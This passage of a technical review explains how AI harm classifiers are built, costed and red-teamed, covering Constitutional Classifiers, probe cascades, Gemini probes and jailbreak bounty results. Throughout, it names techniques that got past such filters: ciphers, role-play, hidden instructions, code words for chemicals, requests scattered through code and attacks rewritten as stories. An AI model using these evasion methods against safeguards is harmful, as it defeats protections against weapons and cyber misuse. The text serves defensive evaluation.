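The Qwen Team's headline figure uses whichever mode did better on each benchmark. With strict mode on every benchmark, Qwen3Guard still leads on responses but falls behind WildGuard and PolyGuard on prompts. The team's choice is defensible, because benchmarks define harm differently and an operator can choose the mode that suits its own rules. Among the prompt benchmarks, strict mode scores 14.5 points higher than loose mode on Aegis but 13.3 points lower on ToxicChat. Differences of a few points between models are therefore weak evidence of which one is better at recognising harm.

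In Mistral's more recent tests, the three-billion-parameter Shieldstral matched the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard, with both averaging 84.9% on text. When Calvi and colleagues tested how well models followed new rules, gpt-oss-safeguard scored 94.1% and Shieldstral 91.3%, but gpt-oss-safeguard had to write out its reasoning first, while Shieldstral answers with a single token.

A classifier with a good F1 score may still have an unacceptable false-positive rate. Suppose a test contains 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless texts, and a classifier's precision and recall are both 85%. It catches 850 harmful texts and flags 150 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 15%. That is 300 times the 0.05% flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured on live traffic. A much higher threshold would reduce the number of harmless texts flagged, but you can't tell from the F1 score how many harmful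 ones the classifier would still catch.

A classifier may also score well on a public benchmark because it saw the prompts, or very similar ones, in training. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested guard models on 1,300 published prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B scored 91.0% on the published prompts, the highest of any model tested, and 33.8% on the new ones. Memorisation could explain the gap, but the new prompts were also harder, because they hid the harm in a context instead of stating it openly. The comparison cannot separate the two explanations, but either way an operator cannot rely on the 91.0% score to predict how well the model will handle prompts like the new ones.

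A fixed list of prompts also doesn't test whether the classifier can stop an attacker who changes a failed request and tries again. To test that, developers have to let people attack the system.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers is the most thoroughly documented example of such a test. Sharma and colleagues trained an input classifier to judge prompts and an output classifier to judge responses without seeing the prompt. The input classifier predicts the next word after a description of its task, much as Shieldstral does. It also flags any attempt to teach the model a cipher, regardless of the message's content, because coded answers could get past the output classifier.

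The output classifier has to judge unfinished text. It is a language model with an extra layer that turns its internal state after each token t into a probability p_t that the complete response will be harmful. Training minimises

L = λ · L_text + Σ_t BCE(y, p_t)

where y is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as p_t moves away from y. L_text is the ordinary penalty for predicting the next token badly, which keeps the model from forgetting how language works, and λ sets its importance. Every beginning of a harmful response carries the label "harmful", even if it is only a polite introduction, so the classifier learns how often such beginnings lead to harm.

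A service cannot take back a decision to stop a response. Sharma and colleagues therefore wanted the classifier to train on its highest score so far, but this made training unstable. They began with the current score and gradually shifted to the maximum:

p_t = (1 − ω) · σ(z_t) + ω · max σ(z_τ), over all tokens τ up to t

Here z_t is the output of the extra layer, σ is the logistic function, and ω rises from 0 to 1 during the first three quarters of training. In a comparison, predicting the next word worked better than the extra layer for output classifiers too, but the extra layer made streaming simpler.

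The results of the two main systems are easy to confuse. The prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, used classifiers made from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The later system covered only chemical weapons and used classifiers made from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. The well-known figures for refusals and computing overhead come from the later system, while the long red-teaming programme tested the prototype.

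To test the later system, Anthropic generated 10,000 attack prompts, including some designed to get past classifiers. The classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Of the attacks, 5,681 used techniques absent from the classifiers' training data, so the system also blocked kinds of attack it had not been trained on. The result may be slightly optimistic, because Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds to stop as many attacks as possible in their jailbreak dataset. In 1.17% of attempts, the user would have received harmful information before the output classifier stopped the response.

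The 0.38-point rise in refusals on Claude.ai was not statistically significant. But on 1,000 chemistry-related conversations from WildChat, Claude alone refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%. On difficult chemistry questions from GPQA, a benchmark written by scientists, the classifiers wrongly blocked 26.05%. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the small ones were not good enough at chemistry.

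The 23.7% computing overhead is an estimate based on Anthropic's prices and assumes an efficient implementation. Conversations in the sampled traffic averaged about 19,300 input tokens and 600 output tokens, so nearly all of the extra cost came from processing the input.

### Thousands of hours of attacks

To test the prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to a two-month programme, and about 183 actively took part. Participants knew how the system was built and tried to find one jailbreak that would make it answer ten questions about weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for each report, depending on how many questions the system answered. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a helpful-only model would give. Participants could submit a second attempt after learning which of their answers had passed.

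Sharma and colleagues estimate that this took 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no single report answered more than five questions, though the most successful participant answered six across several reports.

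Many of the best reports exploited weaknesses in the grading. Some participants replaced the name of a toxin with a harmless general term, and others got very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected phrases. The prototype may therefore have been somewhat stronger than the figures suggest. But the test shows only what a filter can achieve when its developer does little to limit false positives.

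Simon Willison, a software developer, was disappointed that Anthropic looked only for a universal jailbreak, because a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues answer this objection in part with a simple model of a multi-step project. Someone with an unprotected model completes each step with probability 0.95. With the classifiers, they get a full answer 60% of the time and a partial one 40% of the time, and a partial answer leads to success half the time, so the probability per step falls to 0.6 · 0.95 + 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.77. Over ten steps, the chance of success falls from 60% to 7%. Over 50 steps, this arithmetic gives a reduction by a factor of about 36,000, though Sharma and colleagues report about 100,000.

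This result assumes that the attacker gets only one try at each step. If the attacker can tell when a step has failed and gets three independent tries, the probability of completing each step with the classifiers rises to 98.8%. The chance of completing 50 steps is then 54% with the classifiers and 99% without them, so the classifiers reduce it by a factor of less than two instead of tens of thousands. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that real people could recover from some mistakes by asking again. Retries may be expensive in a laboratory, but the calculation is a poor reason to dismiss partial jailbreaks.

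From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of Claude guarded by classifiers meant to block chemical-weapons requests. The challenge had eight levels. The 339 people who passed at least the first spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. One of them had a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic considered another a borderline case. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

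The successful methods included ciphers, role-play, instructions hidden in the prompt, and harmless code words for dangerous chemicals. Two test conditions helped the attackers. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test it in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout, although in normal service it could have investigated users who triggered them repeatedly and fixed the weakness. Even so, volunteers defeated the system within a week, so a classifier of this kind delays attackers, which gives its operator time to notice and respond.

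### What a separate classifier adds, and where it fails

A comparison by Sharma and colleagues shows how much the classifiers add to the main model's own training. They replayed a sample of prompts from the red-teaming programme on several versions of the system:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% |
| Model trained to refuse harmful requests | about 14% |
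| The same with an input classifier | 2% |
| The same with input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

The first figure is low because many attackers changed the meaning of the original question to get past the classifiers, so even an unprotected model often failed to give the forbidden answer. The attackers wrote their prompts against a system with classifiers, so the table may understate how well those classifiers would work against other attacks.

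A developer can also update a separate classifier, for example by editing its constitution, without retraining the main model. In early experiments by Sharma and colleagues, training the main model on successful attacks did not reliably protect it against the same attacks in another form, such as code instead of ordinary text. An operator can also use a separate classifier for each risk, as DeLuca and colleagues do at IBM, so that changing the self-harm classifier does not affect the one for personal data.

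Harm classifiers are weaker in unfamiliar languages. In Mistral's tests, Shieldstral had an F1 score of 91.4% on English prompts but only 55.5% on Indonesian ones. Differences between the test sets could explain part of the gap, but gpt-oss-safeguard scored 78.5% on the same Indonesian prompts, so a classifier can do better on them. Shieldstral scored 94.1% on Indonesian responses, which is a reason to check responses even when a prompt has passed. Translating the training data helps with languages the developer has thought of, but an attacker can choose any language the main model understands.

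Ciphers and invented codes pose the same problem in a more extreme form. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers were meant to flag any text they could not read, yet ciphers still helped people beat the public challenge. But such disguises can make the main model less useful. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, some jailbreaks reduced a model's score on difficult science questions from 74% to as low as 32%. Other jailbreaks lowered the score less, and attackers can look for those.

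A user can also spread a harmful request over many messages that each look innocent. A classifier that reads only the latest message will miss it, while one that reads the whole conversation needs more computation and has to connect pieces that may be far apart. Sharma and colleagues trained their classifiers on generated multi-turn conversations, and some of their red-teamers still tried to escalate gradually. Anthropic later found that its classifiers remained vulnerable to requests scattered through computer code. Part of the weakness was that they judged the output separately from the input, so the successor system uses an exchange classifier. It still cannot connect requests that a user makes in separate conversations.

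A penetration tester and a criminal can send the same request, and more training data cannot show which intent is behind it. Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label and Shieldstral's adjustable question let the operator choose how to treat such requests, but neither identifies the user's intent.

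## Running filters on all traffic: delay and cost

A harm classifier has to check every exchange to find the few harmful ones, so its operator pays to run it on all traffic. Larger classifiers tend to make fewer mistakes, but an operator who cannot afford to run one on millions of harmless exchanges has to use a smaller one or leave some traffic unchecked.

### What each family adds

If a user waits F seconds for the first token and g seconds for each later one, a response of n tokens takes about F + n · g seconds. The operator also pays for computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication. A language model with N parameters uses roughly 2N FLOPs for each token it reads or writes. A model with 70 billion parameters uses about 140 billion FLOPs per token, and a guard model with 8 billion parameters that reads the same text adds about 16 billion,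 or 11%.

The ranges in this table come from tests on different hardware, so only large differences between rows are meaningful.

| Filter | Added to the first token | Added to each later token | Added computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting by training | Nothing | Nothing | Almost none |
| Reweighting during generation | 15 to 42 ms | 10% to over 400% | One or more extra model passes per token |
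| Hard shield | A few ms or less | Almost nothing | Almost none |
| Guard model | About 30 to 90 ms | Nothing, if it runs alongside | A second model's pass over the text |
| Activation probe | About 4 ms | About 2 ms or less | Almost none |

Training leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so the reweighted model runs as fast as the original. Its responses take longer only if it has also learned to reason about safety before answering, because each token of reasoning takes as long to generate as a token of the answer.

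Reweighting during generation is usually the slowest option for the user. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, compared several such methods with a hard rule on the same hardware. Their aim was to stop Llama 3.1 70B from reciting copyrighted books, but the mechanisms are the same as for harmful text. Their own method mixes the main model's probabilities with those of a small model trained only on freely licensed text:

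π′(t) ∝ π(t) · ( π_safe(t) / π(t) )^a

At each step, the software chooses a so that the total divergence from the safe model stays within a fixed budget.

| Method | How it works | First token | Slowdown | FLOPs per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | | 181 ms | 1.0× | 140 billion |
| MemFree | Rule that blocks listed word sequences | 186 ms | 1.0× | 140 billion |
| Anchored Decoding | Mixes in a 1.8-billion-parameter model | 196 ms | 1.1× | 143.6 billion |
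| CP-Fuse | Balances the same two models | 211 ms | 1.3× | 143.6 billion |
| RCAD | Runs the main model twice per token | 224 ms | 2.0× | 280 billion |

The small model adds only 2.6% to the FLOPs, but the two methods that use it are 10% and 30% slower, so FLOPs alone underestimate the delay. He et al. attribute their own method's slowdown to moving data and waiting for both models to be ready.

The slowdown can be much larger when the main model is small. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) reports generation times for main models with 8 billion parameters. Its own method, which mixes in the probabilities of a 3-billion-parameter safety-trained model, took about twice as long as unfiltered generation, and three other methods took 2.4 to 5.4 times as long. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), ARGS, which uses a reward model to score candidate tokens at every step, took an average of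 14.05 seconds per prompt. Best-of-N sampling multiplies the generation work by N.

Hard shields are fast because they only compare text or look up a state. In *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026), pattern checks took less than a millisecond, and a filter with several layers of local checks took 2.5 ms on average. A shield that needs a language model to interpret free text, as MENTOR does, is slower because it has to wait for that model.

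### Measured delays of guard models

A guard model's delay depends heavily on how much it writes. *RealGuard* (2026) measured 29 ms for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, which writes about three tokens per verdict. Roblox Guard, which writes about 54, took 244 ms. The 8-billion-parameter version of GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before its verdict, took 792 ms. *RealGuard* replaces the written reasoning with a few internal computation steps, which cut the delay to 57 ms and slightly improved the F1 score on prompts.

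A smaller classifier usually returns a result sooner, but it does not necessarily handle more traffic. The *Opir* (2026) classifiers, which process a text in one pass without generating any, took 9 to 26 ms for 1,024 tokens, while an 8-billion-parameter guard model from Nvidia took 98 ms. The paper describes all its classifiers as at least ten times faster, but by its own figures the largest is 3.8 times faster. In the same test, the largest classifier processed 51 texts per second and Nvidia's model processed 62. The two ran on different serving software, which may explain why the slower model had higher throughput.

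Some checks also take much longer than the average. One version of the prompt filter in *Reflex-Guard* took 53 ms on average, but one check in 100 took 326 ms or longer. In a conversation with 20 messages, the chance of at least one such delay is about 18% if the delays are independent.

A probe that classifies text from the main model's activations needs little extra computation, because the main model computes those activations anyway. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), separate guard models with 7 to 9 billion parameters took 50 to 90 ms. A probe took 26 ms when it needed its own pass through a language model and 4 ms when it shared the main model's pass.

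Even a small delay per token adds up if the software checks every token before releasing it. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attached a classifier with about 16 million parameters to an 8-billion-parameter model. The classifier, which selects four layers to read for each token, added 2.33 ms per token, so a response of 1,024 tokens took 21.7 seconds instead of 19.3, or 12% longer. In return, the user sees only tokens that the classifier has checked. An operator can reduce the delay by checking tokens in batches, but must then either hold back each batch until it is checked or accept that some harmful text may reach the user first.

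### Reading the prompt and response together

Most of these measurements come from research tests on single machines. Cunningham and colleagues describe how Anthropic reduced the compute used by classifiers that detect content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons enough to run them on all of a model's traffic. They built four systems in turn, and the first change increased the compute the classifiers used.

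The starting point was Anthropic's older pair of classifiers, one for prompts and one for responses. Attackers got past this pair by scattering a request through harmless material and having the model answer in code words. An exchange classifier makes both tricks harder because it reads the prompt and response together. It can use the prompt to interpret code words in the response, and it can detect the scattered request when the model starts to put the pieces together in its answer. The reassembled text often resembles the ciphers that the older prompt classifier had already learned to block.

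An exchange classifier has to check each response once for every batch of tokens. To avoid processing a long prompt again each time, the software stores the classifier's intermediate results and computes only what the new tokens require. Cunningham and colleagues reused the old prompt classifier, made from Claude Haiku 3.5, instead of training a new one, because it also worked well on exchanges. But it was larger than the model that had been checking responses, so the new system cost 50% more than the old pair of classifiers.

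To test the systems, Anthropic paid red-teamers to look for high-risk vulnerabilities, which are attacks that get detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about these weapons. They found 13 in 695,000 queries to the old pair and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 got detailed answers to all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours each to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours to find. The two systems protected different Claude models, but the researchers expect this to matter little because robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

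### Putting a cheaper classifier first

Cunningham and colleagues then reduced the cost with a cascade. A small classifier reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which makes the final decision. If the small classifier costs a fraction c as much as the large one, and passes on a share e of the traffic, then

cost of the cascade / cost of the large classifier on all traffic = c + e

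Their small classifier cost about a third as much as the large one and escalated about 10% of traffic, so the cascade costs about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the large classifier on all traffic. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that cost (0.33 / 0.43), so escalating fewer exchanges would save little. At 5% the cascade would still cost 0.38, and getting below 0.33 would require a cheaper first stage.

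The small classifier can wrongly flag many harmless exchanges, because a false alarm leads to another check instead of a refusal. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their internal red-teaming. Missed attacks matter more, because they never reach the large classifier. If the small classifier flags 98% of attacks and the large one blocks 95% of those, the cascade blocks about 93% of all attacks.

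The whole system cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier. A more efficient large classifier, made from Claude Haiku 4.5, reduced the cost by a factor of three on its own. That leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade, somewhat less than the calculated 2.3. The difference may come from rounding in the published inputs, or from escalated exchanges being longer than average.

Red-teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost exactly the same rate as for the exchange classifier. None of these attacks got the model to answer all the questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. But according to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for this system, using automated tools and substantial effort. A good result in a bounty programme is therefore weak evidence of how well a system will resist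 the most skilled attackers.

### Making the first stage almost free

To make the first stage cheaper, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. At each token t, the probe takes the main model's activations from all its layers, multiplies each by a learned weight, and adds the results to get a score:

z_t = W · ψ_t + b

Here ψ_t is the list of activations, W is the list of weights and b is a constant. The researchers use Google's Gemma models to illustrate the difference in compute. For a main model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, the probe needs 2 · 46 · 4,096 FLOPs per token, or about 377,000. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion FLOPs to read the same token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

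Training such a probe is difficult because the labels apply to whole exchanges, while the probe has to judge every token. A harmful response may begin with several harmless sentences, and the label does not show where the harm starts. Single tokens can also get high scores by chance. The researchers dealt with the chance scores by averaging over the last 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16

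If one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −2, the average is about −1.4, so the single high score does not look harmful. In use, the software instead keeps a running average that gives older tokens less and less weight, so it stores only one number rather than the last 16 scores.

For the labelling problem, they changed the training loss:

L = Σ w_t · BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), where w_t = exp(z̄_t) / Σ exp(z̄_s), summed over all scored positions s

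As before, y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, σ turns a score into a probability, and BCE penalises predictions far from y. The weight w_t is new, and it is largest where the probe's harm score is highest. If a harmful response has average scores of −3 in its introduction, −1 in the middle and 4 at the dangerous part, the three positions get weights of about 0.1%, 0.7% and 99.2%. Giving the introduction a low score therefore adds almost nothing to the loss, whereas an unweighted loss would penalise the probe for not predicting harm from the first sentence.

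In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalizes a confident false alarm, because nearly all the weight falls on it. This suits a streaming filter, in which one false alarm is enough to stop the response. For their output classifier, Sharma and colleagues had used a method that gradually shifted to the highest score so far. The new loss also worked better for probes than that method did.

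The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose attacks were not in its training data. With thresholds set to block 0.1% of WildChat conversations, it stopped more attacks than the small classifier from the cascade and almost as many as the large one. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded when the probe read all layers, and more succeeded when it read fewer. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. The attacks also had not been adapted to the probe, because they came from a fixed collection.

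Combining the probe with the large classifier stopped more attacks than using either alone or combining the large and small classifiers. This seems to be because the probe and the large classifier make more independent errors, as their rankings of the red-teaming exchanges agreed less than the two classifiers' rankings did. The researchers chose the weights for each combination on the same data they used to test it, so the measured gains are probably slightly too high, although equal weights did nearly as well.

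### The production system

In the final system, the probe scores every exchange while Claude writes. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software sends the exchange to a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

The probe's score still counts after escalation, so the classifier's score must be far from it to reverse the result. With a probe score of 2, a classifier score of −4 gives a final score of −0.7, while a classifier score of −1 gives 0.65.

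From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, where the filter's verdicts don't affect what users receive. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic. Since the probe uses almost no compute, the cascade formula puts the system's compute at 0.055 times that of running the classifier on all traffic, compared with 0.43 times for the earlier cascade. This 7.9-fold reduction agrees with the roughly eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. On their fixed collection of attacks, a similar combination used 100 times less compute than the classifier alone, but at an escalation rate of 5.5% the saving is about 18-fold.

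These are their results for all four systems:

| System | Computing overhead, relative to the older pair | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

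The overhead column compares the filters only with each other. Anthropic estimates that the production system would add roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system. The percentage would be higher for a main model that needs less computation, because the classifier uses the same amount whichever model it protects.

Refusal rates improved less than Anthropic's summary suggests. It describes the 0.05% rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% reported for the original classifiers. But that 0.38% was a statistically insignificant rise in refusals, which Sharma and colleagues measured in 2025 for classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. The 0.073% in the table comes from a later version of the same design, with a broader scope and thresholds set on WildChat. Refusals fell by about a third from that version, and both intermediate systems refused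 less than the final one.

The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 queries, and it took 30 hours to discover. One case is too few to estimate a precise rate. If the production system were no better than the two-stage cascade, and queries were independent, red-teamers would still have about a 48% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries. If it were no better than the older pair, the chance would be about 12%. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards between campaigns, which makes the rates harder to compare.

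Anthropic's claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak for this system depends on how the term is defined. No attack got the model to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unprotected model. But the one high-risk vulnerability produced answers to more than five, and the paper's own definition requires only a majority.

Since the probe flags harmless scientific requests more often, scientists probably account for a disproportionate share of the escalated 5.5%. If the software pauses the response during the second check, they wait more often than other users, which an average delay over all traffic would not show.

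### Probes on very long prompts

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes cost less than 1/10,000 as much as asking a language model to judge each prompt. But Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones.

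The failure depends on how a probe combines its scores for individual tokens. A probe that averages them misses a short harmful request in a large body of code. If 50 tokens score 10 and 900,000 score −1, the average is still about −1. Taking the highest score avoids this problem but makes false alarms more likely in long texts, because each additional token is another chance for one. The researchers' compromise, which they call the max of rolling means, takes a weighted average of the scores in every window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. Anthropic's probe smooths its scores over a similar length.

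| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% |
| Attention probe, learned weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Probe that takes the highest scores | 0.4% | 7.8% | 15.3% |
| Max of rolling means | 3.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% |

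Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. The attention probe in the table missed most long attacks. All the other classifiers flagged a far larger share of harmless long prompts than the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's system refused. The comparison is not quite fair, since the Gemini prompts were unusually long and ordinary security work closely resembles an attack.

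Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade, but with two thresholds. It allows a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, blocks it if the score is above the upper one, and sends it to Gemini 2.5 Flash if the score is in between. The probe can therefore block a prompt without a second check, which saves computation but leaves its most confident mistakes uncorrected. In Anthropic's system, every exchange that the probe flags gets a second check.

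The Gemini cascade made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone at about 1/50 of the cost, though the error bars overlap. The exact saving is uncertain because the paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. If those prompts cost as much to judge as the rest, the cascade would cut costs by a factor of about 12 or 33, respectively.

Google has deployed probes based on this work in Gemini. The experiments covered only prompts, so they provide no evidence about stopping a response partway through. They also cast some doubt on Anthropic's argument that a model's internal activations are much harder to manipulate than its output. When another model rewrote attacks as natural-sounding stories, the rolling-means probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. A variant of the probe that took the highest scores when in use missed 23%, but its overall results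 varied much more between training runs. Anthropic's probe might do better because it reads every layer and covers the response as well as the prompt, while the Gemini probes read one layer and cover only the prompt.

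## Testing resistance to bypass, alone and in combination

Kramár and colleagues' Gemini probe missed far more attacks after another model rewrote them, so any measure of bypass resistance depends on the attacks used as well as the filter.

### How testers measure resistance

The easiest test to run replays a fixed set of attacks and measures the share that succeed. A developer can repeat it after every change to check that old jailbreaks still fail. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also began a new round of red-teaming, since replaying known attacks cannot reveal unknown ones.

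Fixed sets of attacks tend to make a defence look stronger than it is. The developer may have trained the filter on the same attacks or similar ones, as the Qwen Team may have done with Qwen3Guard. The attacks were often designed to beat older defences, and a real attacker would revise an attack that failed.

Testing with a fixed set of attacks also measures the average share of harmful requests that those attacks unlock, while an attacker needs only the one attack that unlocks the most, which may be outside the set. If 999 of 1,000 attacks never succeed and one succeeds on every request, the average success rate is 0.1%, yet anyone who finds the working attack can get an answer to every harmful request.

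OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a worst-case rate for the model without its production classifiers. This test gets harder as the attacker gets more attempts, because the model has to withstand all of them. A single false alarm from the grader also counts as a defeat. OpenAI calls the results directional rather than definitive.

Testers can also record how many hours an expert needs to find the first universal jailbreak. This measures effort directly and lets the attacker adapt, but each test usually produces a single number that depends heavily on luck. If success is equally likely in every hour of searching and takes ten hours on average, about one search in ten will succeed within an hour, and about one in ten will take more than 23 hours. The result also depends on the expert's skill and on which jailbreaks are already public.

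In large bounty programmes, such as the one for Constitutional Classifiers++, developers count vulnerabilities per thousand attacking queries. If n independent queries find nothing, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 100,000 queries, that is 0.03 vulnerabilities per thousand. Real queries are not independent, because a red-teamer may send hundreds of variants of one idea, so the uncertainty is larger than this formula implies. The rate also falls when participants waste queries, even if the filter is no stronger.

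The research nonprofit FAR.AI instead estimates how much it would cost to find a universal jailbreak. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its researchers sent several hundred thousand automatically generated attack prompts to four models under identical conditions. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

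| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all domains, $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably over $14,000 |

These estimates assume an attacker who uses FAR.AI's software with little effort. For some models, expert help produced about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI describes its ranking as a lower bound, not proof that a model is secure.

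The technical paper *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains that dividing total spending by the number of jailbreaks found would give a misleading cost per jailbreak. If testers spend $3,000 and find 300 jailbreaks, the average is $10 each. But if all 300 are minor variants of one method found halfway through, the first one cost $1,500. The paper therefore separately estimates the cost of finding one jailbreak.

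Human reviewers who checked samples of the automatic grader's verdicts found that it had missed 21 of 85 successful attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so this model may be even easier to break than its price suggests. They found no successful attacks in the samples for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so the grader's miss rate on those models is unknown.

Results from different programmes are hard to compare because their definitions differ. An attack that gets detailed answers to six of eight questions counts as a high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's programme but falls just short of FAR.AI's threshold for a universal jailbreak. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, has drafted a common scale. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the scale gives a jailbreak separate scores from 0 to 3 for capability gain, scope, ease of deployment and ease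 of discovery.

### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The broadest independent evidence comes from the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests safeguards in partnership with the leading developers. The institute's red team found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, and the jailbroken models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

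The institute compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert using a publicly known vulnerability broke the older one in ten minutes. Breaking the newer one took over seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

The direction of this change is clearer than its size. If search times vary as randomly as in the ten-hour example, one measurement per model is consistent with a true ratio anywhere between about 1 and 1,600. The two searches were also not directly comparable, because somebody else had already found the vulnerability in the older model. The figure comes from only two selected systems, and the UK AI Security Institute found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some other recent models.

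Protection varied between domains even within one model. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the head of the institute's red team, reports that finding a jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. A likely reason is that developers often build extra monitors for a single category. Biological misuse may also be easier to defend against because fewer harmless requests resemble it. Coverage was uneven within categories too, and models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. A long search time in one domain is therefore weak evidence of the system's overall coverage.

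Open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove, were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones, according to Davies.

More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, scores on a science benchmark accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The UK AI Security Institute attributes differences in robustness mainly to how much effort developers put into their defences.

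Later results fit this pattern. The Decoder reports that the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks for agents. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also mentions a six-hour attack on OpenAI's newest chatbot, probably the same test.

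OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The institute still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the reported attacks before release, but the institute expected further red-teaming to find similar ones.

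FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it tested the model with a fixed toolkit after OpenAI had made these repairs, so the two results are compatible. They show how much the choice of attacker matters. A buyer who saw only the $14,000 estimate could easily overestimate the protection against a skilled team.

### Jailbreaks that preserve capability

Some safety arguments assume that jailbreaks make a model less useful. One jailbreak, for example, cut a model's science score from 74% to 32%. If every successful attack had this effect, a filter that some attacks bypass would still prevent much of the harm.

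Anthropic's *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that an automated attack evaded deployed classifiers in 92–100% of test queries while reducing the models' capability by less than 5%.

Developers can therefore no longer rely on capability loss as a layer of protection. In Sharma and colleagues' ten-step project, an unprotected model has a 0.95 probability of completing each step. To see how much capability loss matters, suppose that a jailbreak reduces this probability in the same proportion as the benchmark score.

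| Model | One try per step | Three tries per step |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 60% | 99.9% |
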